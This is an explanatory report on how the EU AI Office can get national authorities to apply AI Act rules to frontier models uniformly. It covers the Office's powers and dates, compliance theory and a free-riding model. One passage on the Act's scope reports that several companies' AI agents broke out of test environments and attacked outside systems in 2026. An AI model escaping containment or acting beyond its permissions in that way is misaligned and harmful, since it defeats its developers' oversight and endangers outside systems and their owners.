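# How a central AI regulator with limited powers can get frontier-model rules applied uniformly

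## What a central AI regulator can do itself and what it needs others to do

A central AI regulator is a public body responsible for one set of AI rules across several jurisdictions. The main working example is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products) and some of the products that companies build on them. It applies the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and which EU legislators amended in July 2026. The AI Office and its national counterparts began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

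Such rules are hard to apply evenly because enforcement is largely national. A developer (a company that builds a model or system and offers it to others, which the Act calls a "provider") can put a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) on sale in every country on the same day. But inspectors, courts and police belong to national governments, as do most of the officials who would know which local hospitals, banks and city councils have started using the model. If the authority in one country tests a product and orders it off the market while the authority next door never opens a file, the developer is treated differently in the two countries under the same law.

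### What "uniform" can mean

Uniform compliance means that like cases meet the same requirements and the same response in every jurisdiction. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, has a similar aim, described in recital 3 as "effective, simple and uniform application of the relevant rules". But "uniform" can refer to the text of the rules, their interpretation, the effort authorities put in or the outcome, and a regulator can achieve uniformity in some of these without the others.

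A company might use another company's model to build a tool that sorts job applications, then sell it across the EU. The legal text governing the tool would be nearly the same everywhere because the AI Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The main differences would be in penalties, since Article 99 lets each member state write its own penalty rules beneath common ceilings and decide how far its public bodies can be fined. National authorities may also interpret the same text differently. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the company may conclude under Article 6(3) that its tool poses too little risk to count, and one authority may accept that conclusion while another rejects it. Authorities that agree on the interpretation may still differ in how thoroughly they check the tool, if one runs its own tests and another only reads the documents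 the company sends.

Outcome is the most visible of the four and the easiest to misread. Two authorities that have never fined anyone may both be idle, or may both oversee careful companies. If most developers are based in one country, the authority there should have more cases than its neighbours, even if all of them treat companies the same way. Outcomes are uniform if similar cases end in similar ways, which nobody can tell from the total number of cases or fines.

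A central regulator can do much on its own to make interpretation of the rules more uniform by publishing guidelines. It has much less control over the effort put into applying them, because that depends on the staff and time others commit.

### Developers on one side, national authorities on the other

The AI Office's position towards developers is very different from its position towards national authorities. It has several direct tools against the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand their documents, test their models, order changes or a withdrawal, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these among the most far-reaching powers over frontier AI that any government has claimed. The Act covers every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever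 the provider is based, and a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it before doing so.

The AI Office does have "few direct tools" for influencing national authorities. Under Article 70 those authorities exercise their powers independently, and the Act gives the AI Office no general power to order one of them to open an investigation, put more people on it or finish by a given date. The AI Office can publish guidelines, propose joint investigations and call on national authorities for help in its own cases. It also runs the secretariat of the AI Board, the committee of member states, but has no vote there.

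The Commission's one strong power in its relationship with national authorities is in Article 81, which lets it rule on whether a national measure against an AI system is justified and requires the member states to act accordingly. The procedure starts only after a national authority has taken a measure, so the Commission cannot use it when an authority does nothing. If the inaction persists, the Commission can use the infringement procedure to take the member state to court for not applying EU law, but that is an action against a government, and it rests on the EU treaties.

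The 2026 amendments left this imbalance mostly unchanged. To make supervision more coherent, the legislators moved a class of cases from national authorities to the AI Office, but they did not give the Office authority over how national authorities handle the remaining cases.

### Who supervises what

Article 88 of the EU AI Act, the central provision, gives the Commission sole legal authority to supervise general-purpose AI models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 162*, this arrangement is meant to make the best use of EU-level expertise. The AI Office has no separate legal existence, since under Article 3(47) a reference to it counts as a reference to the Commission.

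All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (with some relief for open-source releases). Heavier duties apply to the smaller group that develops models "with systemic risk", the nearest thing in EU law to frontier models. These developers must also evaluate their models and try to break the safeguards, assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

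A model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model on other criteria, and it can change the threshold by secondary legislation. Because the threshold depends on the amount of computation and not on how a model compares with others, a model can stay above it long after better ones appear, so the legal category will tend to be wider than the frontier.

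By default, national authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or the application sorter above. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, found only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. The note also cites researchers who think the decentralised part of the scheme remains dominant and could lead to uneven enforcement. The amendments have since moved oversight of some systems to Brussels, but the researchers' judgement still looks right for most high-risk uses.

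The systems that did move are set out in Article 75, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system when the same company, or the same corporate group, develops both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep several sensitive areas even where system and model have the same maker:

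- AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts
- safety components of critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- AI for the administration of justice

Suppose a company trains a model and sells its own chatbot built on it. The AI Office supervises both. If a second company builds the application sorter on the same model, a national authority supervises the sorter, while the AI Office still supervises the model. A city council that uses the chatbot on its help desk is a "deployer", a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The council answers to a national authority for its own duties, while the chatbot's maker still answers to the AI Office. If an EU institution uses the chatbot, the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for that use.

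Other bodies advise these supervisors but cannot decide cases. The AI Board has one representative per member state and issues opinions and recommendations. The scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. National authorities can also call on its members. The panel's advice may carry some weight in practice. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office was following that advice when it put questions to two US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in October 2026.

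### The powers and their dates

The table lists the AI Office's tools, including those added by the amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. "Operators" are mainly the providers of the AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. The last column shows the position on 9 November 2026. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, still spoke of investigations as a possible next step on that date.

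| Tool | Whom it binds | Article | Available from | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Nobody by law; developers may rely on it to show compliance | 56 | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Designation of a model as a systemic risk | Its developer | 51, 52 | 2 August 2025 | None reported |
| Request for information | Model developers | 91 | 2 August 2026 | Yes, since 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluation of a model, including source code | Model developers | 92 | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
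| Measures, up to withdrawal or recall | Model developers | 93 | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Binding commitments on systemic risk | The developer that offers them | 93(3) | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Fines for model developers | Model developers | 101 | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Information requests, access orders, orders to retain data | Operators | 75a (new) | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
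| Remote and on-site inspection | Operators | 75a(4) (new) | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Binding commitments on AI systems | The operator that offers them | 75b (new) | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Non-compliance decisions, fines, periodic penalty payments | Operators | 75c (new) | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Certification before sale | Providers of high-risk systems that need an outside check | 75(1e) (new) | 2 August 2026, but high-risk duties start later | None reported |
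| Call for help in the AI Office's own cases | National authorities | 75(1b), 75a(5) (new) | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Proposal for a joint investigation | Nobody | 74(11) | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Ruling on a national measure | Member states | 81 | 2 August 2026 | None reported |
| Guidelines | Nobody by law | 96 | 2 August 2026; some appeared earlier | Yes |

The enforcement record is short and consists of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had found no infringement and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's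 *Hugging-Face-Hack*, though some headlines in October less exactly announced an "investigation" of the two companies.

The rules themselves arrive in stages.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first group of prohibited AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers; the governance bodies; the articles on national penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content |
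| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The duties on AI models took effect a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It spent that year receiving information and holding what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, so it had some groundwork in place when its powers began. For AI systems, the AI Office has its powers before the high-risk duties apply. It can already enter an operator's premises, but until December 2027 only to enforce the bans, the transparency duties and a few minor provisions.

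The AI Office may also be weaker against developers in practice than on paper because it can carry out on-site inspections only for AI systems. The articles on models (88 to 94) provide for access to documents, interfaces and source code, but give no right to enter a laboratory. It is unclear whether the AI Office could inspect a company's chatbot and collect evidence about the model beneath it. Article 75a(8) limits the use of such evidence to "the purpose of this Regulation", which is wide enough to include the rules on models, but nobody has tried using an inspection this way.

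The other reason is a dispute about when the Act starts to apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several companies' AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems during 2026, and that lawyers doubt the Act covers such cases. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but holds that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading has some support in the text, since Article 55 obliges developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But it is not settled law, and a fine based on it would very probably go to the Court of Justice.

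The Commission can also use its powers under other laws. On 2 December 2026, the day the newest bans took effect, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to request information about "nudification" apps from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). However, under recital 32 of the amending regulation, officials may use what they learn under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

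### What the AI Office still needs

The AI Office has no police force and no courts. Before it inspects an operator, it must inform the national authority in the country where the operator has its main base or legal representative. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter the premises, the AI Office must ask a national judge for it. The judge may check whether the planned coercion is arbitrary or excessive, but may not question the need for the inspection. National authorities must give the AI Office the help it needs, but they follow their own procedures, so the same inspection could go more smoothly in one country than in another. A national authority must also take part in any case that involves a public authority's data or AI system.

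The AI Office can test a model remotely without any national authority, but it needs the developer to grant access and competent evaluators to run the tests. Christoph says few independent evaluators can assess frontier models.

The AI Office also needs help finding out about incidents. Developers must report serious incidents with systemic-risk models directly to it. But Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that these reports had not given the Commission an overall view, that it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO, she added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Victims are more likely to notice, and they will often complain first to an authority in their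 own country and language.

The Act has channels for passing such knowledge upwards. Once those duties apply, providers of most high-risk systems will report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened, and that authority must notify the European Commission at once. A national authority that suspects an operator under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must answer within four months. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. National authorities can also get information from the AI Office. If an investigation of a high-risk system stalls because the authority cannot get facts about the underlying model, it may apply to the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

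The widest gap in the AI Office's powers is over deployers. Its exclusive competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. The employer that feeds applications into the sorter, the bank and the city council remain under national supervision, and recital 31 of the amending regulation confirms this was deliberate. The AI Office can require a developer to write careful instructions for its chatbot where the rules call for them. But it has to leave it to national authorities to make sure that thousands of organisations in 27 countries follow those instructions, and it can only learn from those authorities whether the organisations do.

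Finally, the AI Office does not control its own budget. Article 64 provides for "adequate resources", but without prejudice to the EU's budget procedure, so the sum is open to negotiation each time. Fines on operators go into the general EU budget. The AI Office may recover the costs of its work from an operator that has broken the rules, but the articles on models contain no such provision, so the supervision of frontier developers depends on what the Commission can spare. Christoph calls the unit for systemic-risk models small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Since the AI Office is legally the Commission, the Commission will be evaluating itself. A further review, due by August 2029,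 must cover whether the EU needs a separate agency.

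## Working out why compliance differs between countries

When one national authority pursues a case about an AI product and another leaves a similar one alone, the AI Office needs to know why before it can choose a remedy. The second authority may have nobody who can test the product, or it may read the law differently. It may also have decided that the case is not worth pursuing, or that a local company should be treated leniently. Experts and money help an authority that is unable to act, and guidance helps one that finds the rules unclear, but an unwilling authority needs a reason to change its mind. The wrong remedy can make matters worse. A fine on a country whose authority has no engineers leaves less money for hiring them, and a grant to an unwilling authority gives it money but no reason to act.

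### The signs of each cause

The best evidence is usually the pattern across an authority's files. An authority short of staff or skills tends to be late with everything, including files where no local interest is at stake. If it is late only with files about local companies and handles those about foreign companies quickly, it evidently has the staff and skills to do the work. When the rules are unclear, several countries tend to have trouble with the same provision at the same time but handle the rest of the Act without difficulty.

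The maker of the application sorter can claim under Article 6(3) that it poses too little risk to count as high-risk. If six authorities disagree about when to accept that claim, but each treats local and foreign companies alike, the article's wording is the likely cause. If a seventh accepts the claim only from companies in its own country, favouritism is more likely.

An authority's explanations, and its reactions to help, provide further signs.

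| | Inability | Unclear rules | Unwillingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing files | All kinds, worst where the product needs technical testing | Those that turn on one disputed provision | Those about local companies, or where the harm falls abroad |
| The authority's explanation | Names the missing staff, skills, equipment or powers | Sets out a reading of the law and applies it to everyone | Changes from file to file |
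| After an offer of experts | Accepts, and output rises | May accept, but the disagreement remains | Declines, or accepts and still does not act |
| After new guidance | Little changes | Decisions converge | New objections replace the old ones |
| Remedy | Staff, money, shared experts | Guidelines, court rulings | Monitoring, publicity, penalties |

These signs are based on reasoning about incentives, because there is hardly any record of AI cases. Before the high-risk duties start, the AI Office should decide what it wants to know about each file: when the authority opened it, how much testing it needed, where the company is based, where the affected people live and what help the authority had.

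Simple averages can still mislead. The home authority (the one in the country where a developer has its main base or legal representative) may have the hardest files because the largest companies are local. This complication is familiar from the long argument over Ireland's data-protection cases. Suppose an authority needs 16 months for a complicated file and 4 months for a simple one, whichever company is involved. If eight in ten of its local files are complicated but only two in ten of its foreign files are, it will average 13.6 months on local files and 6.4 on foreign ones. The gap looks like favouritism, even though the authority treats local and foreign companies alike. The comparison has to be between local and foreign files of similar difficulty.

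An agency may be unable to enforce the rules because the country is too poor to staff it, or because ministers would rather have a weak agency. Either could explain why authorities were named late. To tell which is more likely, the central regulator could look at how the same government funds comparable regulators, and whether it funded AI promotion in a year when it gave nothing to AI supervision. If ministers want the agency to be weak, training its few inspectors will not do much.

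An unwilling authority also has a good reason to claim that it can't enforce the rules, since admitting that it won't would bring pressure instead of money. The central regulator can test the claim fairly easily by offering experts, though the response can mislead. An overstretched authority may decline because it has nobody to look after the visitors, and a cynical one may accept them and give them other work. The important evidence is whether work resumes on the stalled files.

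Some unwillingness to comply has causes other than calculated gain. The OECD (1993) listed a collapse of belief in the law and procedural injustice as sources of non-compliance, alongside the cost of regulation. An authority that resists because it thinks the AI Office dismissed its objections may want a hearing, and a penalty could well harden its resistance.

### Management against enforcement

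Scholars of international treaties have argued since the early 1990s over which of these causes matters most. Those who favour the management approach blame non-compliance mainly on inability or unclear rules, and recommend help, guidance and negotiation. Those who favour the enforcement approach think it is mainly a choice, and recommend monitoring and penalties.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the classic case for management. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore assume that states mostly keep their agreements, and defend this assumption as plausible and useful. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of reassessing its burdens every time.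 Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to keep their word. On this view, wilful breaches are infrequent, and most apparent breaches come from ambiguous language, limited capacity or the time that large changes take.

Their best example of limited capacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the member states had fully reported their annual use of these chemicals, as the treaty required. An expert group found that the great majority of the states that had not were developing countries, most of which could not report without technical help, so threats would not have solved the problem.

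Chayes and Chayes also distinguish duties that a state can meet by not doing something from duties that require it to build something. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide it has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes laws, scientists, inspectors and money. The AI Act's demands on member states are closer to the sulphur case, because a state can pass every law the Act requires and still have nobody able to examine a hiring tool.

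Countries may exploit an ambiguous rule deliberately. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed certain Soviet radars only on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where it was arguable whether they were still on the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction contributed to the Soviet decision to build the radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. An AI authority could test a vague provision in the same way, so the AI Office should probably respond to a doubtful interpretation early, even when the first case is trivial.

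Those who favour enforcement reply that a good compliance record may only show how little the treaties require. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. One district cuts rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make as few mistakes in concert as those in another district. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break.

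Downs and colleagues call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it takes heavier punishment to stop them. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold them to a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

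They also dispute the Montreal example, arguing that most of the reductions came before countries ratified the treaty. Their example of deliberate breach is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an unusually ambitious agreement. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and the battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, a gap that neither vague wording nor a lack of skill explains.

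A later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998), reports a strong correlation (0.74) between depth and the extent of enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. This does not prove that the enforcement provisions produced the compliance, because governments serious about a problem may write both deep duties and strong penalties into the same agreement.

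The selection argument shows that high compliance with easy rules is weak evidence of how countries will comply with hard ones. It does not show that penalties are necessary, as Downs and colleagues admit. The AI Office should therefore judge national authorities by how they handle cases where enforcement would go against their government's interests. The Act requires little of a country with no AI industry to protect, but a good deal of one whose government regards a local developer as a national asset. Such a country may name its authority on time and answer every questionnaire, yet still be lenient with that developer.

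Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that nations comply with international rules when they give up little by doing so, and defect otherwise. He is writing about restraint between rival powers at the frontier of AI development, where military advantage is at stake and violations are hard to detect. EU member states share a court and a large body of law, so his pessimism applies to them only in part.

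Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argues that management and enforcement complement each other. He found that EU member states breached EU law both because they had incentives to defect and because of legislative and administrative weakness. The EU responds with what he calls a "management-enforcement ladder". The lower rungs are funds, transitional periods, exchanges of officials and interpretative guidelines. The higher rungs are monitoring, legal proceedings, informal bargaining and, at the top, financial sanctions. Tallberg compares the EU with regimes for trade, the environment and human rights, and concludes that each set of tools works better when the other is present, and that existing management tools became more effective where a regime added enforcement.

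This is the most convincing of the three positions, at least for the EU. But when a national authority merely neglects its files, the ladder has no step between persuading the authority and taking the whole member state to court.

### What EU infringement cases add

*Why Noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) draws on much more evidence. Börzel built a database of the Commission's infringement cases against 28 member states in 11 policy sectors between 1978 and 2017. Her main measure is the reasoned opinion, the formal step at which the Commission tells a government that it is in breach and may go to court. Because more laws and more member states create more opportunities for a breach, she also calculates the number of opinions relative to those opportunities. She first compares the 15 older members statistically from 1979 to 2012, then repeats the analysis with 25 members and with data up to 2017.

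Her explanation combines power (a state's voting weight in the EU), administrative capacity and politicization, meaning political controversy at home about the EU. These factors matter both when governments shape a rule and when they have to apply it. According to a review of the book, also headed *Why Noncompliance*, voting power, a capable administration and a Eurosceptic public all affect how far a government can shape EU law. A government that got the rule it wanted presumably has less reason to break it.

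Börzel finds that non-compliance has declined since 1994, although the amount of EU law kept growing. Countries still differ, with Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and France complying least and Denmark, Finland, Austria, the Netherlands and Germany doing better. Börzel also shows that neither the newer members in Central and Eastern Europe nor the Eurosceptic members are the cause of the problem, so the AI Office should be wary of predicting compliance from a country's reputation. Inability can hardly explain the whole group of poor compliers, because France has a large and well-staffed administration.

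Compliance varies even more between sectors than between countries. Börzel notes that the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, generally among the best compliers, were as reluctant as Spain, Italy and Greece to follow EU asylum law. When a capable state resists one kind of rule, that suggests it is unwilling to comply rather than unable. She also observes that governments in breach usually argue that the law does not cover the case at hand, or that the Commission has misunderstood what it requires. Some will have been sincere, but any government can make these arguments, and a regulator that accepts every such disagreement as honest confusion will overestimate how much guidance can achieve.

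According to Börzel, non-compliance is concentrated in areas where the EU seeks to protect citizens' rights. The AI Act covers both product safety and fundamental rights, so compliance might vary more between countries for AI in policing or migration than for AI in lifts. This is a guess, because neither part of the Act has been in force long enough to check.

Infringement data are a limited guide to what authorities do each day because they include only breaches that the Commission found and chose to pursue. Thomann and Sager (2017) give several reasons to think that research on legal compliance gives an incomplete picture of how countries implement EU rules. Even where a state's legislation is faultless, its inspectors may do little to enforce it, and this will often be the AI Office's problem.

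### Free-riding, with numbers

An authority may neglect its cases without being hostile to the rules. It may be free-riding, which means benefiting from other authorities' enforcement while leaving the work to them. Free-riding can be the sensible choice for each authority even when it leaves all of them worse off, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Ten authorities can each pursue one case against an AI company. An authority spends 3 on its case, which produces a benefit of 10 because the company fixes its product for the whole market. The ten countries share that benefit equally, so each gets 1. An authority that acts alone ends up with 1 − 3 = −2. If all ten act, each gets 1 from every case and spends 3 on its own, which leaves 10 − 3 = 7. If only nine act, the tenth gets 9. An authority is better off by 2 if it neglects its case, whatever the others do. If all ten reason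 this way, each gets 0 instead of 7.

A penalty can change the calculation if the expected loss exceeds the gain from neglect. As Downs puts the general principle, the threat has to offset what the violator stands to gain, and a sum that merely compensates the victims may be too small. Suppose the central regulator detects neglect a quarter of the time. A penalty of 8 then has an expected cost of 2, so it must be above 8 to deter. In general:

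penalty > (cost of the case − own share of the benefit + any reward for leniency) ÷ chance of detection

| Authority | Cost | Own share | Reward for leniency | Gain from neglect | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Attracts investment by being lenient | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Has no specialists | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Has no specialists but borrows them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

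The authority that gains 4 in investment by being lenient needs a threat three times as heavy as the ordinary one. Countries could realistically compete for investment in this way under the AI Act. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) examines sandboxes, schemes in which a company tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. Ahern writes that governments set these schemes up early partly to attract AI businesses, and that if national practices differ, companies may shop around for the most favourable one, which she calls "sandbox arbitrage". The Act does not let a sandbox relax the legal rules, so countries would have to compete by interpreting those rules in companies' favour. Ahern describes this as a risk and does not report that any authority has traded leniency for investment.

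The authority without specialists needs the largest penalty to deter it, but it is also the easiest to help. Its cost is 9 because it has to hire consultants or learn as it goes. A penalty above 32 would make it spend 9 to produce 10, for a net gain of 1 to the whole group. If other authorities lend it experts and its cost falls to 3, the penalty only has to exceed 8. The group also gains if the loan costs the lenders less than 6 per case.

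Better detection also helps. If the central regulator finds half of all neglected cases instead of a quarter, the three original thresholds drop to 4, 12 and 16. Unclear rules raise the thresholds. If a court has an even chance of rejecting the authority's reading of the law, the authority's expected share of the benefit falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold for an ordinary authority rises from 8 to 10. The regulator will also find it harder to prove neglect when the authority can say it doubted its legal position. If that halves the chance of detection, the threshold doubles from 10 to 20.

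The number of authorities also matters. With three, each would receive a third of the benefit, 3.33, and would find the case worth pursuing alone. With 27, each receives 0.37, and the penalty has to exceed about 10.5. Downs adds that the incentive to punish violators also falls as the membership grows. In the example with ten authorities, getting one negligent authority to resume its work is worth only 1 to each of the others, so none of them would give up more than 1 to achieve it. If the other nine all retaliated by dropping their own cases, the offender would lose 9, but each of them would lose 6.

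The assumption most likely to fail is that benefits are split equally. When a company sells across the EU but employs people mainly in one country, the home authority faces much of the political backlash from a case, while most of the protected users live elsewhere. Its share of the benefits may then be far below 1. When the victims are local, its share is larger, and it may need no outside pressure. The location of the harm therefore belongs among the signs of unwillingness.

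The example also treats inability to comply as a high cost, when it may be an absolute limit. An authority with a budget of 5 cannot spend 9, whatever the threat. It also assumes that the penalty falls on whoever decides whether to comply. A fine on a member state comes out of the national treasury, and the head of an independent agency may hardly notice it. The threat must be credible too, which is doubtful as long as the AI Office cannot fine an authority.

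The example also simplifies in two ways that make free-riding look more tempting than it often is. Authorities deal with each other for years, so one that never does its share may find its colleagues unhelpful when it needs them. Many officials also take their duties seriously without calculating what they gain, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The example leaves out mistaken accusations too, but a regulator that relies on heavy penalties to make up for poor detection will sometimes punish an authority that examined a case honestly and found nothing wrong.

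### The central regulator's own incentives

An authority that expects the AI Office to step in can save its 3 and still collect its 1. EU governments have long behaved this way towards the Commission. The treaties allow one member state to take another to court for breaking EU law, but Tallberg found that they hardly ever do. They leave it to the Commission because litigation is expensive, invites retaliation and strains diplomatic relations, and because a case looks more acceptable when a neutral institution brings it. The last reason is fair, and some work should be done centrally. But it becomes a problem when authorities send the AI Office their hard cases and keep the easy ones without also sending staff.

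Governments can free-ride on the centre's budget too. Each member state pays into the EU budget as a whole, so it cannot withhold its contribution for the AI Office alone. But when that budget is negotiated, it can press for spending within its own borders rather than for a larger AI Office, whose benefits are spread thinly across all members. A government that hopes to shield a local developer has a further reason to prefer a small office.

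The Commission has reasons to avoid a damaging fight with national governments. It needs their votes for its other proposals, a court case can take years, and a defeat would weaken its position in later disputes. It may also face foreign political pressure when the company concerned is American. Patient dialogue with an authority that has no intention of acting can therefore suit both sides. Čavoški, who examined EU environmental cases from 2007 to 2013, found that the Commission applied the management approach more effectively than enforcement, which it had not used to its full potential. The Commission may have judged soundly what works, or it may have preferred the easier option.

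An institution that judges others' compliance also has an interest in how its own records look. Börzel recounts in her preface that in 2000 she found large mismatches between the totals in the Commission's annual reports and the individual cases listed in their annexes. An official attributed the mismatches to reporting methods, and she accepted his explanation. When she said she would use her own count, he objected that this would undermine the credibility of the published data. The Commission then offered her individual cases from its internal database on condition that she did not use her own data. If the AI Office published comparable file-level data on national enforcement, with business secrets removed, outside researchers could check its diagnoses without accepting such a condition.

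## Agreeing what the rules require

A central regulator is better able to tackle unclear rules alone than any other cause of uneven compliance. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" those risks but gives very little detail on how, so the regulator has plenty to interpret.

Two careful developers could both obey that instruction and still act very differently. One might study whether its model helps people make biological weapons while the other studies election propaganda. If both study weapons, one might test the version it sells, which refuses most dangerous requests, and the other a version without safeguards. They may also tolerate different amounts of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. The first developer would hold back any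 model that raises the chance above 20%, while the second sets its limit at 40%. The first delays its launch and the second goes ahead, yet both can claim to have assessed and mitigated the risk.

### Guidelines, templates, codes and standards

The EU narrows such duties with four kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How fast it can change | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
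| Guidelines | The Commission | No company, national authority or court | Months | They arrive late, or a court reads the law differently |
| Template | The Commission | Developers, where the Act requires them to use it | Weeks or months | Companies fill in the boxes and think no further |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from developers and others | Nobody by law | Nine months for the first one | Companies refuse to sign, or bargain the content down |
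| Technical standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody by law, but following one brings a legal advantage | Slowest of the four | It is not ready when the duty starts |

The Commission published its guidelines for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, after consulting on a draft in April. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The guidelines set numerical thresholds for some broad terms. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes such criteria as indicative, so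 a developer whose model is near the threshold can still dispute its classification.

The European Commission also answers questions informally through its AI Act help desk. It has said there that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that the existing rules for models and systems cover agents, and it has explained which parts of the code of practice apply to them. It called these views preliminary. They are useful to a company that needs an answer quickly, but they are a poor basis for its defence in court.

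Templates make answers comparable. Developers must publish a summary of their training content using a form that the AI Office provides, so anyone can see which sections a company filled in with little detail.

Technical standards have the strongest legal effect. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, gets a "presumption of conformity", so the regulator must treat it as compliant unless there is evidence that it is not. But the standards for high-risk AI systems were late. The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products. They also warned that late guidance and standards make member states more likely to interpret the rules differently.

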